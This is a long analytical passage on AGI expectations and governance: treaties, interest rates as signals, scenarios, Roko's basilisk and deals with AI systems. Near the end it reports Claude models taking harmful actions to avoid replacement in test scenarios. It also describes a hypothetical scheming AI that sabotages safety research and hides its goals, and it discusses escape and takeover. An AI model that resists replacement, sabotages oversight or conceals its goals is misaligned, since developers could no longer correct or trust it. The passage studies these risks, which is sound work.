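On the same day as Altman and Brockman, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the government's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

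The compact requires governments to agree on hardly anything about the future system. A government that expects superintelligence in 2028 and one that expects it never can both promise to keep humans in control. The weakness of the idea is that two governments racing each other can also make this promise, because "human oversight" could mean that engineers approve every change to a model or that a committee reads a report once a year. The promise to disclose incidents is more specific and may be more useful, since reports of models evading their safeguards are the nearest thing AI has to an early warning. The experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues suggests that such reports will change behaviour only if they show fairly precisely how close the danger is.

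In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. That same month, Miotti (2026) urged governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

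People who think superintelligence is impossible could accept a ban on it, because they would be giving up nothing. But a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late, so the bill also forbids its precursors, which gives the sceptics something to lose. An article in the magazine Reason makes that objection in its title, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. To ban precursors, the bill's supporters have to agree on which abilities lead to superintelligence, and that is much harder than agreeing that superintelligence would be dangerous. If the bill became law, American companies would no longer need to trust each other, because a court could punish any of them that broke it, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

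In November, Congressman Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Prime Minister Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and Kaplan, a company scientist, wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". All three singled out the same event within weeks of each other, so it is probably becoming a focal point. But it is hard to tell when human direction ends, because people can withdraw from research gradually, as MiniMax's engineers have begun to do by leaving most of their new code to AI.

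### A draft treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have written the most detailed of these proposals. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until it could be done safely, which might take decades. The coalition would also aim to stop development before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research.

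The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

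The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers could make dangerous progress without exceeding the limits. Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and send inspectors to check how owners used them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building. Members could offer other countries access to computers if they joined, and apply sanctions if that failed.

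The parties would have to agree that superintelligence is too dangerous to build soon, but they could have different reasons for thinking so. Scher and colleagues are mainly worried that it would escape control and wipe out humanity. A government that was more afraid of mass unemployment, terrorism or a war over AI could sign the same treaty. The two leading countries would also need to believe that inspectors would catch cheating. Otherwise, each would expect the other to keep working on superintelligence in secret.

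Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead. They estimate that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is a reason not to pause alone, but it also makes a joint halt more attractive, because a country only six months ahead can't be sure of winning. If the United States drew further ahead, it would find the bargain harder to accept. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, but they hope to have a text ready if that changes.

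### The testing deal that fell through

OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly tried to arrange something far more modest, which was to run safety tests on each other's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says they drew up contracts and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". The account comes from a website for investors that relied on a podcast's summary of earlier reporting, so it is weak evidence even that the deal existed in this form.

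Ehsan suggests several reasons why lawyers might have objected. A rival with access to a model could learn its weaknesses or use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. If the rival found a serious danger and the company released the model anyway, the warning could be used against it in court. The company would take on these risks immediately, while the public would share the benefit of safer models.

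To make this deal, the companies needed to agree only on which present models to test, how to test them and who would see the results, not on superintelligence. If the report is accurate, the obstacle was worry about secrets and liability rather than the lack of a shared view of the future, and the larger agreements would face the same worries. An independent tester could keep each company's secrets from the other, and a law that required testing would remove the advantage of refusing. Ehsan warns that if the two companies certified each other, they could make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market while making no one much safer.

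## Whether expecting AGI lengthens or shortens planning

Treaties and shared tests take years to arrange, and few people will work on them unless they are planning that far ahead. Expecting AGI can lengthen or shorten people's planning. People who think a choice made in the next decade could settle how humans live for thousands of years have a practical reason to care about the distant future. But if they think the world is about to change beyond recognition, they may see no point in starting anything that would pay off in 2041.

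The same person can lengthen some plans and shorten others. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, worked to prevent a nuclear war but did not expect to live long enough to draw a pension.

### Why the far future became a practical concern

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is one of the most important things we can do, mainly because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. But we seldom know how to help people so far in the future. A Dutch merchant in 1626, for example, would have had little idea how to benefit the people of 2026.

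AGI seems to remove this difficulty because it might soon cause something permanent, most clearly extinction. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes another possibility. A dictatorship often weakens when its founder dies, but AI systems can be copied exactly and need not die, so a government that relied on them might keep the same goals for as long as civilisation lasted.

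Longtermists often support their case with high estimates of existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of a catastrophe that destroys humanity or its long-term potential by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction alone. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) uses a rough figure of 20% per century and argues that such high estimates do not make reducing the risk more valuable.

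In Thorstad's simplest model, every century is equally good and equally dangerous. If the risk is 20% per century and humanity survives this one, it can expect five centuries in all, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, which is worth 0.1 centuries. If the risk is only 1%, survival is worth 100 centuries, but cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by only a tenth of a point, which is also worth 0.1 centuries. The value is the same because a higher starting risk makes a one-tenth cut larger but proportionally shortens the future that humanity can expect if it survives.

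They stop cancelling if the risk is high now and low afterwards, which longtermists call the time of perils. The table applies the model to invented figures.

| Risk of extinction | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 0.1 centuries |
| 1% in every century | 0.1 centuries |
| 20% this century, then 1% per century | 2 centuries |
| 20% this century, then 0.1% per century | 20 centuries |
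| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% per century | 2.8 centuries |

Reducing a high present existential risk has enormous value only if the risk will soon fall to almost nothing. In a post for Practical Ethics, Thorstad calls this assumption, known as the time of perils, the only viable way to combine a high present risk with an astronomical value for reducing it, but considers it questionable.

The risk might fall so far because societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, attribute a model of this kind to Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which risk first rises and then falls. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that dealing with one danger at a time will not be enough, and that humanity needs "a real game-changer". Many people who worry about AGI see it as both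 the greatest danger of the period and the game-changer that could end it, because a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent wars and pandemics.

That is possible, but the superintelligence would have to cut the risk from everything else by a factor of a hundred or more, stay under good control itself, and stop anyone from building a worse one. A system powerful enough to do this could also impose the permanent dictatorship that Finnveden and colleagues describe. The risk would also have to stay low for a very long time. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion years, the risk would have to average about 1.4 in a million per century. According to a summary of Thorstad's *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he argues that leading models leave out such considerations and exaggerate, by many orders of magnitude,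 the value of reducing risk.

Thorstad's objection weakens longtermism much more than it weakens the case for preventing a disaster. Cutting the chance of extinction by two percentage points would save, on average, 160 million of the people now alive, so even a government that gave no weight to the distant future would have good reason to pay for it.

### Why a payoff fifteen years away can seem worthless

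Suppose that each year brings a 10% chance of a change so large that it makes a project pointless. The project then has a 90% chance of surviving one year and about a 21% chance (0.9^15) of surviving fifteen. If the annual chance of such a change is 2%, the project has about a 74% chance of surviving fifteen years.

| Chance of upheaval each year | Payoff in 3 years still matters | Payoff in 15 years still matters | Payoff in 30 years still matters |
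|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 73% | 21% | 4% |

A hospital might have to choose between new scheduling software, worth 40 in three years, and a programme to train its own radiologists, worth 100 in fifteen. If AGI would make the radiologists unnecessary and has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the software is worth about 38 today and the training 74. At 10% a year, the software is worth 29 and the training 21. The higher chance of AGI would lead the managers to switch to the software, even if they learned nothing new about either project.

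Much depends on whether AGI would make the project pointless. A training programme might lose its purpose, but a flood wall will keep out water no matter who runs the economy. Other projects become more valuable, such as a plan for handling AGI's arrival. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it has a 79% chance of arriving within fifteen years, so such a plan will probably be needed.

The plan also has to be finished before AGI arrives, and if it takes fifteen years, the chance of that is only 21%. Longtermists who expect AGI soon therefore have reason to choose quick projects, such as advising a legislature this year, over slow ones, such as founding a university department, even though they hope the results will last for thousands of years.

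### What interest rates ought to reveal

Chow and colleagues propose using long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to test whether markets expect transformative AI. They define this as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction. Investors who expected either outcome soon would have less reason to save, because they would expect to be much richer or dead. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers would have to offer higher real rates. Share prices would be harder to interpret, because fast growth might raise them while the prospect of extinction would lower them.

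The simplest version of the test uses the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* is how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. Growth of 1% then gives a fairly normal interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Even if *σ* were 2, the top of the range economists usually consider, growth of 30% would give 16%. If people thought there was a 10% chance of extinction each year, that would raise *ρ*, and a lender would want about 11 percentage points more interest, just as the hospital wanted a much larger payoff from a distant project.

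When Chow and colleagues first presented the test, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. In March 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in at least 20 years, but still far below 31%. Halperin concluded only that investors weren't confidently expecting an enormous acceleration in growth soon. If they expected 5% growth, which would itself be astounding, that would be hard to detect from interest rates.

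The test may be weaker still, because even a substantial chance of upheaval would raise interest rates only slightly. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that, by the time a 30-year bond pays out, everybody will be either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. The bond is then worth about 20% less to them, which adds about three-quarters of a percentage point to the annual rate over 30 years. If the normal rate is 2%, the rate in March 2026 is roughly what we would expect if investors saw a 20% chance of such an upheaval by 2056. Monetary policy could also have raised rates to that level, and Halperin thinks this is the likelier explanation. Investors who were 90% sure of upheaval would demand an annual rate of about 10%, so the test does count against the claim that markets share the confidence of people in San Francisco.

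### Objections to reading beliefs from interest rates

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. The form matters because the Ramsey rule assumes that each extra dollar means less to people as they get richer. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that new goods could prevent this. If AI led to a treatment that added twenty healthy years to life, even rich people might be glad to have saved for it, and the prospect of fast growth would not make them save less. They also acknowledge that uncertainty can lower interest rates, because people who are unsure of their future income save more as a precaution.

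The effect on saving also depends on who expects to gain. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models an economy where households that are wealthier when AGI arrives will control more of the AI labour that follows. Households that expect AGI therefore have a reason to save more. One-year interest rates in the model still rise to between 10% and 16%, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that people have stopped saving.

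In a later model by the same economist, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AGI lowers interest rates instead. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), the explanation is that AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer, perhaps because AI will do their jobs, so they want to save.

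Interest rates also respond to the AI boom itself. Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that investment in data centres is pushing American rates up, but lower investment in housing is offsetting this for now. A rise in rates might therefore reflect only demand for computers.

### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi avoided some of these problems by looking at short periods. They examined the yields on American government bonds, meaning the returns investors get, around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks after the release. If AI news raised expectations of explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen.

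Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this could be chance by repeating the analysis 5,000 times, each time with random dates from the same years. For the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, a change as large as the real one would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect, after adjusting for the many kinds of bond they tested. For 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, which is not strong evidence.

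They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the release dates and later around the other 13. Bond yields fell clearly around the 17 dates and did not change significantly around the 13. The pattern did not depend on any one release, which matters because OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse also moved the bond market.

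If we take the simplest economic model literally, each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that investors started with at least a 2.9% annual chance of either outcome, then became less worried or hopeful as AI progressed faster than expected. Andrews and Farboodi also find the model's assumptions implausible, and they discuss alternatives. AI may be enriching people who save most of what they gain, or it may be making the American government look more likely to repay its debts. However, the price of insurance against an American default did not follow the pattern we would expect if the last explanation were right.

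*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that bond yields fell around releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Averaging across both would hide much of the reaction. The share price of Nvidia, whose chips several of the labs use, showed little unusual movement around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. It would be odd if news about AI moved government bonds but not the shares of the leading AI chipmaker. Bond investors may well be reacting to AI, but we cannot tell from the direction of the change in yields whether they are planning for AGI.

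### What households say about saving

Surveys of ordinary people provide more direct evidence on saving, though they are mostly about jobs. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* used surveys from December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year, after adjusting for differences such as income and age. They may see no point in saving, but they could equally be short of money. Among workers who could afford less in 2025 than in 2024, 35% expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those whose purchasing power had not fallen.

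An experiment in March 2024 came closer to testing the effect of timelines by telling some Americans that AI able to threaten their jobs would arrive very soon and others that it was further away. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed, and people hardly changed their expectations or the policies they wanted. Reading a short text is a weak way to change beliefs, so people who came to expect AGI through their own work might act differently.

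A TribLive commentary, responding to a remark by Elon Musk about retirement, argues on practical grounds for continuing to save because the future is uncertain. If there is a 30% chance that AI makes a pension unnecessary, the other 70% includes futures in which AI has taken the saver's job and the government cannot afford to help. A pension would be worth more than usual in those futures.

### AI 2027 and AI 2040

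A scenario can give people a shared set of dates and events to plan around. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research, a Chinese rival follows close behind, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the companies keep racing and AI kills everybody. In the other, they slow down and a small committee ends up controlling superintelligence.

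The scenario reached people far outside AI research. Vice President J. D. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. CFG, a European think tank, consulted its creators while writing other scenarios. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animal welfare, adapted the accompanying strategy game for leaders of the animal movement. In Warsaw, those leaders played the roles of government officials, AI companies and meat producers. These people were thinking about how AGI would affect their own work, but reading a scenario or playing a game doesn't show that they changed their budgets.

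In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a sequel about how the world could avoid both of the first scenario's endings. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies must publish all their AI research, which lets dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments check that everybody obeys the limits, and each side accepts "mutually assured compute destruction", which, as the name suggests, would let rivals destroy each other's AI computers.

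The writers call this Plan A and compare it with four alternatives. They recommend that governments adopt it and predict what would happen afterwards, but they do not predict that governments will adopt it. They think companies will probably build AI that is smarter than people within one to ten years, so a plan that ends in 2040 requires governments to look further ahead than the companies do.

The AI Futures Project defends scenarios as a way of testing policies. If nobody can write a detailed and plausible story in which a proposal works, the proposal is probably worse than it looked. Scenarios suit this purpose because writing down who does what and when exposes steps that a list of principles leaves out. But a plausible story can still be unlikely. A story with ten important events, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, has only about an 11% chance of coming true.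 Vivid details can make readers forget this, and a government that prepared only for the events of *AI 2027* would be poorly prepared if AI developed differently.

A scenario can also help bring about what it describes. *Plan A* expresses the hope that it will do so, and says that if enough people advocate something good, it can happen. The same effect could make *AI 2027* harmful if officials remember the race it describes better than its warning about how the race ends.

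### What strategy games have found

In strategy games, people act out a scenario instead of reading it. Players of Intelligence Rising act as the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies, and decide how much to spend on new capabilities and on safety. Facilitators who had run 43 sessions reported that races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe usually depended on international cooperation. Players reached agreements, but these were often fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, perhaps because stealing a model was the quickest way to catch up.

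These results agree with the models of racing, but they are not independent evidence for them, because the people who design a game decide how dangerous a race is. The results also rest on facilitators' observations, and players face no real consequences for losing a simulated war. The games are more useful for finding out what people forget to plan for.

RAND has run many games in which players advise on a sudden crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come, a format described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). In RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on an imagined cyberattack by rogue AI agents, players acting as the president's security advisers found that they first needed to know who or what was responsible, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. Ways of tracing an AI agent take years to develop, so a game about a sudden crisis can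 give officials a reason to plan further ahead.

Some participants in exercises about AI have real influence. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, including senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

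Attendance by busy officials is good evidence that they are paying attention, but little evidence that a game changes their decisions. To test that, researchers would have to choose at random which officials play first, then compare what the two groups spend, hire for and propose over the following year. So far, the clearest decisions people have made with future AI in mind are the investments in data centres.

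## Treating the future system as a party to present decisions

Some people decide what to do now by asking how a future system would respond to their choice. An investor who builds a data centre for AGI, by contrast, does not expect the AGI to reward or punish anyone for building it.

People sometimes treat a future government as a party to their present decisions. An official in a dictatorship, for example, may refuse an illegal order because a later government might put those who obeyed on trial. That government does not exist yet and can't threaten anybody, but the official can predict what it would do because new governments often have their own reasons to hold such trials. The same reasoning could apply to a future AI if people could predict its behaviour and it had some reason to respond to what they had done.

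### Cooperation without contact

Philosophers have studied a simple case of this, known as Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a traveller is stranded in the desert and may die without help, and values that risk at a loss of $1 million. A driver will take the traveller to town for $1,000, payable on arrival, but only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay. Once in town, the traveller is safe and gains nothing by paying. A driver who is good at judging people will therefore leave behind anyone who would refuse to pay.

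Causal decision theory, the most popular theory of rational choice, recommends the action with the best effects. Once the traveller is in town, paying has only a cost, so the theory recommends refusing. The driver predicts this and leaves a traveller who follows the theory in the desert. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed treating a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asking "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The driver's prediction depends on the same function, so if its output is "pay", the traveller loses $1,000 but avoids losing $1 million. The traveller's way of deciding leads both to the driver's prediction and, later, to the payment, so the payment does not have to change the past.

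Two agents who never meet could cooperate in a similar way. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But if the players are exact copies, they will make the same choice, so each will get either $10 or $1, and cooperating is better. This remains true if the copies live a century apart and never exchange a message.

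The link between the two choices has to be fairly strong. Suppose a player thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth $10*p* on average and defecting is worth $15 − $14*p*, so cooperating is better only if *p* is above 62.5%. Strangers who happen to think alike may not reach that level, and a human and a superintelligence would probably fall far short of it.

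### The argument of Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko applied these ideas to a future superintelligence in a post on Less Wrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. Roko's argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligence that promotes human values may one day exist, and it would do so much good that it would want to have existed sooner.
2. People alive today can make this more likely by giving money to reduce existential risks.
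3. They will give more if they expect the AI to punish anyone who knew about these risks but did not give all their disposable income.
4. The threat can reach them before the AI exists, because someone who thinks about the AI in enough detail can predict that it would punish them.
5. The AI therefore benefits from being an agent that carries out such punishments, and so it would carry them out.

On this view, people who have heard the argument are in the most danger, because the threat can influence only them. Readers named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, and was not trying to raise money. The post also criticised Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that would pursue what humanity would want on reflection.

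Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made it famous. Outsiders assumed he had banned it because Less Wrong's users believed it, but *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that most of them did not. Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that somebody might repair the argument and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. Roko did report that one person had terrible nightmares about the idea, so the mere idea of an AI that nobody had built, and that would have had no reason to act as Roko described, still did some harm.

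### Why the threat fails

By the time the superintelligence exists, everyone has already donated or not, so punishing people cannot bring it into existence any sooner. The new government in the earlier example can use punishment to discourage future officials from obeying illegal orders, but the superintelligence does not need anybody to create it again. If it follows causal decision theory, it has no reason to punish anyone.

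Roko had in mind an AI that reasons more like Yudkowsky and Soares. For such an agent, a threat can make sense if the victim can tell whether the agent would carry it out. In the Alignment Forum article's example, Alice has read the source code of Bob, an AI that will exist after her. She knows from the code whether Bob would punish her, so the way Bob makes decisions affects what she does.

Nobody can read the code of a superintelligence that has not been designed, so people's fears about it depend on what they have read and how anxious they are. They would have the same fears whether or not the AI would punish them. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never had to carry it out. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, nobody on Earth knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way, even if they tried.

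The threat fails because the AI's actual policy has practically no influence on people who cannot observe it. This matters more than the resources punishment would use. Suppose a person's help is worth 100 to the AI and punishing a person uses resources worth 1. If a policy of punishing made people even two percentage points more likely to help, the AI would gain 2 per person and use at most 1. A superintelligence might need very few resources to punish people, so it is not enough to object that punishment is wasteful.

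Even if a future system could have some influence on present decisions, people would not know which system to obey. One possible superintelligence might punish those who failed to help build it, while another might punish those who built it recklessly. A third might reward people who had spent their money on their children. Someone who gave everything to please the first might provoke the second. Vividly imagining one of these agents is not evidence that it will exist. To have a reason to obey it, a person would need evidence that it is more likely to exist than the agents that want the opposite.

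Finally, people can ignore threats while still accepting trades that benefit both sides, as Yudkowsky recommends. The hitchhiker's bargain is a trade, because both the driver and the traveller are better off than if they had never met. Roko's AI is making a threat, because it only offers not to hurt its victim. If it could predict people well enough to threaten them, it could also predict who would ignore the threat, and would gain nothing by threatening those people.

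Yudkowsky gives an example of how to resist unreasonable demands without always refusing. Two people must agree on how to divide $10, or both get nothing. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other person demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for $5. But nobody has turned such rules into a complete theory that is safe from blackmail. A policy of refusing also does not protect people who would in fact give in.

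### A public agreement for a later superintelligence to enforce

Roko's imagined superintelligence punishes people for not helping to build it. David Manheim's *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (October 2026) proposes almost the reverse. It suggests that people should publicly agree that nobody may profit from breaking an agreement on superintelligence, and that a later superintelligence should punish anyone who does by more than they gained.

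Manheim argues that people who worry about cheating on a treaty against superintelligence are ignoring the superintelligence itself, which will help shape the future once it exists. If it shares human values even roughly, it will understand treachery and unfairness. If it also knows that most people had condemned breaking the agreement, it may refuse to let its makers benefit. Anyone thinking of breaking the agreement would have to take this into account. The proposal is meant to strengthen whatever rules on superintelligence countries and companies adopt.

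The government in the earlier example values a superintelligence under its own control at 100 and an uncontrolled one at −100, and sees a 30% chance of losing control. Breaking the treaty is therefore worth 40 to it on average. Suppose that keeping the treaty is worth 20, and that Manheim's agreement creates some chance that the AI would enforce the treaty and leave the government with an outcome worth 0. If that chance comes out of the 70% chance of keeping control, it has to exceed 20% before keeping the treaty is better. If the AI would also impose a penalty of 50, the chance has to exceed only about 13%. An agreement that takes very little to make could therefore change a close decision, but only if the government believes it might build an AI that would turn against it.

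The AI would probably know about the agreement. Manheim points out that developers would find it hard to keep a famous enough agreement out of the training data. Even if they filtered the data, a superintelligence that dealt with the outside world would soon hear of the agreement. The AI might find it harder to learn who had broken the agreement. A government that defects will rarely admit it, and is more likely to tell its AI that the other side cheated first. An AI whose only evidence comes from that government may punish the wrong country or nobody.

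Whether the AI would care is more doubtful, because the people who break the agreement also train the AI and would try to make it obey them and ignore promises made to others. Manheim grants that this is possible but thinks it would be self-defeating, because an AI that does not care about commitments cannot be trusted. But an AI could reliably obey its makers while caring nothing about their treaties, just as a loyal bodyguard may not mind if the employer cheats at business. Manheim's argument is stronger against makers who want an AI with good values of its own, since they would have to explain to it how it came to exist.

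The AI must also be free to act, because makers who can retrain it or switch it off can stop it from taking away their gains. The agreement therefore has force mainly when the makers have lost control of an AI that still has good values. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that people must stay in control, which OpenAI's leaders and the British government both defended in November 2026. Training AI systems to punish their owners for treachery would also mean trusting the systems to decide who was guilty.

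Manheim's proposal is still much more reasonable than the basilisk. People would state the rule openly beforehand, so nobody would have to guess it by imagining an alien mind. The AI also wouldn't need a strange decision theory. It could punish defectors simply because it believed they deserved it, as a judge may enforce a law older than the judge. Vowing to ignore threats would therefore not protect defectors as it would against an agent that punishes only if its threats work. But the proposal depends on a future AI having this sense of fairness, which nobody can guarantee.

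### Anthropic's promises to its models

People can make promises to an AI system more easily once it exists. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released, and of those it would use heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences it expressed about future models, but did not promise to act on them.

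One reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement had taken harmful actions when they had no other way to object. Anthropic hoped that models would have less reason to do this if retirement were less final. It also mentioned users who were attached to particular models, researchers who wanted to study old ones, and, more speculatively, the possibility that the models' own welfare mattered.

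Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under these rules, in January 2026. Anthropic kept the model available to paying users and gave it a blog for at least three months after it expressed an interest in sharing its "musings". The company did not promise to do the same for other models. Storing weights is cheap, but the cost of keeping models available grows with each model.

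*Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* praised Anthropic's promise for going beyond anything at other labs. *Model weight preservation* agreed that it set a good precedent, but doubted that keeping weights does much for the models directly. A stored model is not running, so the promise allows it to be run later but gives it nothing in the meantime.

*On model weight preservation* describes a hypothetical model so good at making biological weapons, hacking or improving itself that Anthropic has to shut it down at once. If thieves might steal the stored weights, or another AI might help the model escape, keeping the weights could be reckless, and Anthropic should break its promise to keep them. This is a strong case for writing an exception into the promise now. Otherwise, a capable model could work out that Anthropic might delete it in an emergency, but would not know what else Anthropic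 would count as an emergency.

### Deals with AI systems that may be scheming

Some researchers want to offer AI systems payment as well as promises. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take over. Its hypothetical example, CoCo-Q, has automated software engineering by March 2028 and sabotages safety research without being caught. In December the company deploys a stronger model, which later takes over.

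Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, imagines a deal in which CoCo-Q would reveal its hidden goals, stop its sabotage and report any security holes it knew about. In return, the company would give money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests. The foundation would invest most of it until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its word. An AI's confession could be especially valuable because, as Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* observes, schemers try hard not to get caught.

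A weak AI has more reason than a strong one to accept a company's offer. Suppose an AI values control of the future at 100 and thinks it has a 1% chance of getting it. If the company offers it something worth 5 to give up that chance, the AI should accept as long as it thinks the company is more than 20% likely to keep its promise. An AI with a 40% chance of taking over would refuse the same offer even if it trusted the company completely.

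CoCo-Q could instead help its successor take over and hope for a reward. But the two AIs may want different things, and they cannot negotiate before the successor exists. Once the successor had taken over, it would have no need to reward CoCo-Q. CoCo-Q would be relying on the same kind of link across time that Roko's argument lacks. People can bargain with CoCo-Q directly, which gives them an advantage if they can make their promises credible.

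### Why neither side can trust the other

An AI has good reasons to doubt an offer from people. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes how much control people have over what AI systems know. A company can write an AI's instructions, delete its memories and train it on invented documents until it believes false things. Developers also have good reasons to deceive their models, since a test of whether a model would misbehave works only if the model thinks the situation is real. The better developers get at making tests seem real, the harder it is for a model to recognise a genuine offer.

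A genuine offer may not be worth much either. An AI can't own a bank account or sue anyone, so a company could take back its payment. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that the company may have no authority to promise what the AI wants, such as a share of humanity's future resources, and that later leaders could refuse to honour the deal. A foundation would help, because the AI would depend less on the company's word. Paying immediately in something nobody can take back, such as computer time the AI can use as it likes, would help more.

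People have just as much reason to doubt the AI. The taxonomy separates what they can check immediately from what they cannot. Researchers can test whether a way of hiding reasoning works once an AI demonstrates it, but if the AI promises never to seize power, they may not know the promise is unreliable until the AI breaks it. An AI may also pursue different goals in different conversations, so the copy that made the deal may not be able to commit the others to it. Redwood Research suggests training the AI on documents about the deal so that every copy knows the terms.

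Even starting to negotiate is dangerous for a scheming AI, because doing so reveals that it is scheming. The company could then retrain it and give it nothing in return. One solution in the taxonomy is to tell every model to bargain as if it had hidden goals, whether or not it does. Bargaining would then reveal nothing about a model unless it accepted the offer.

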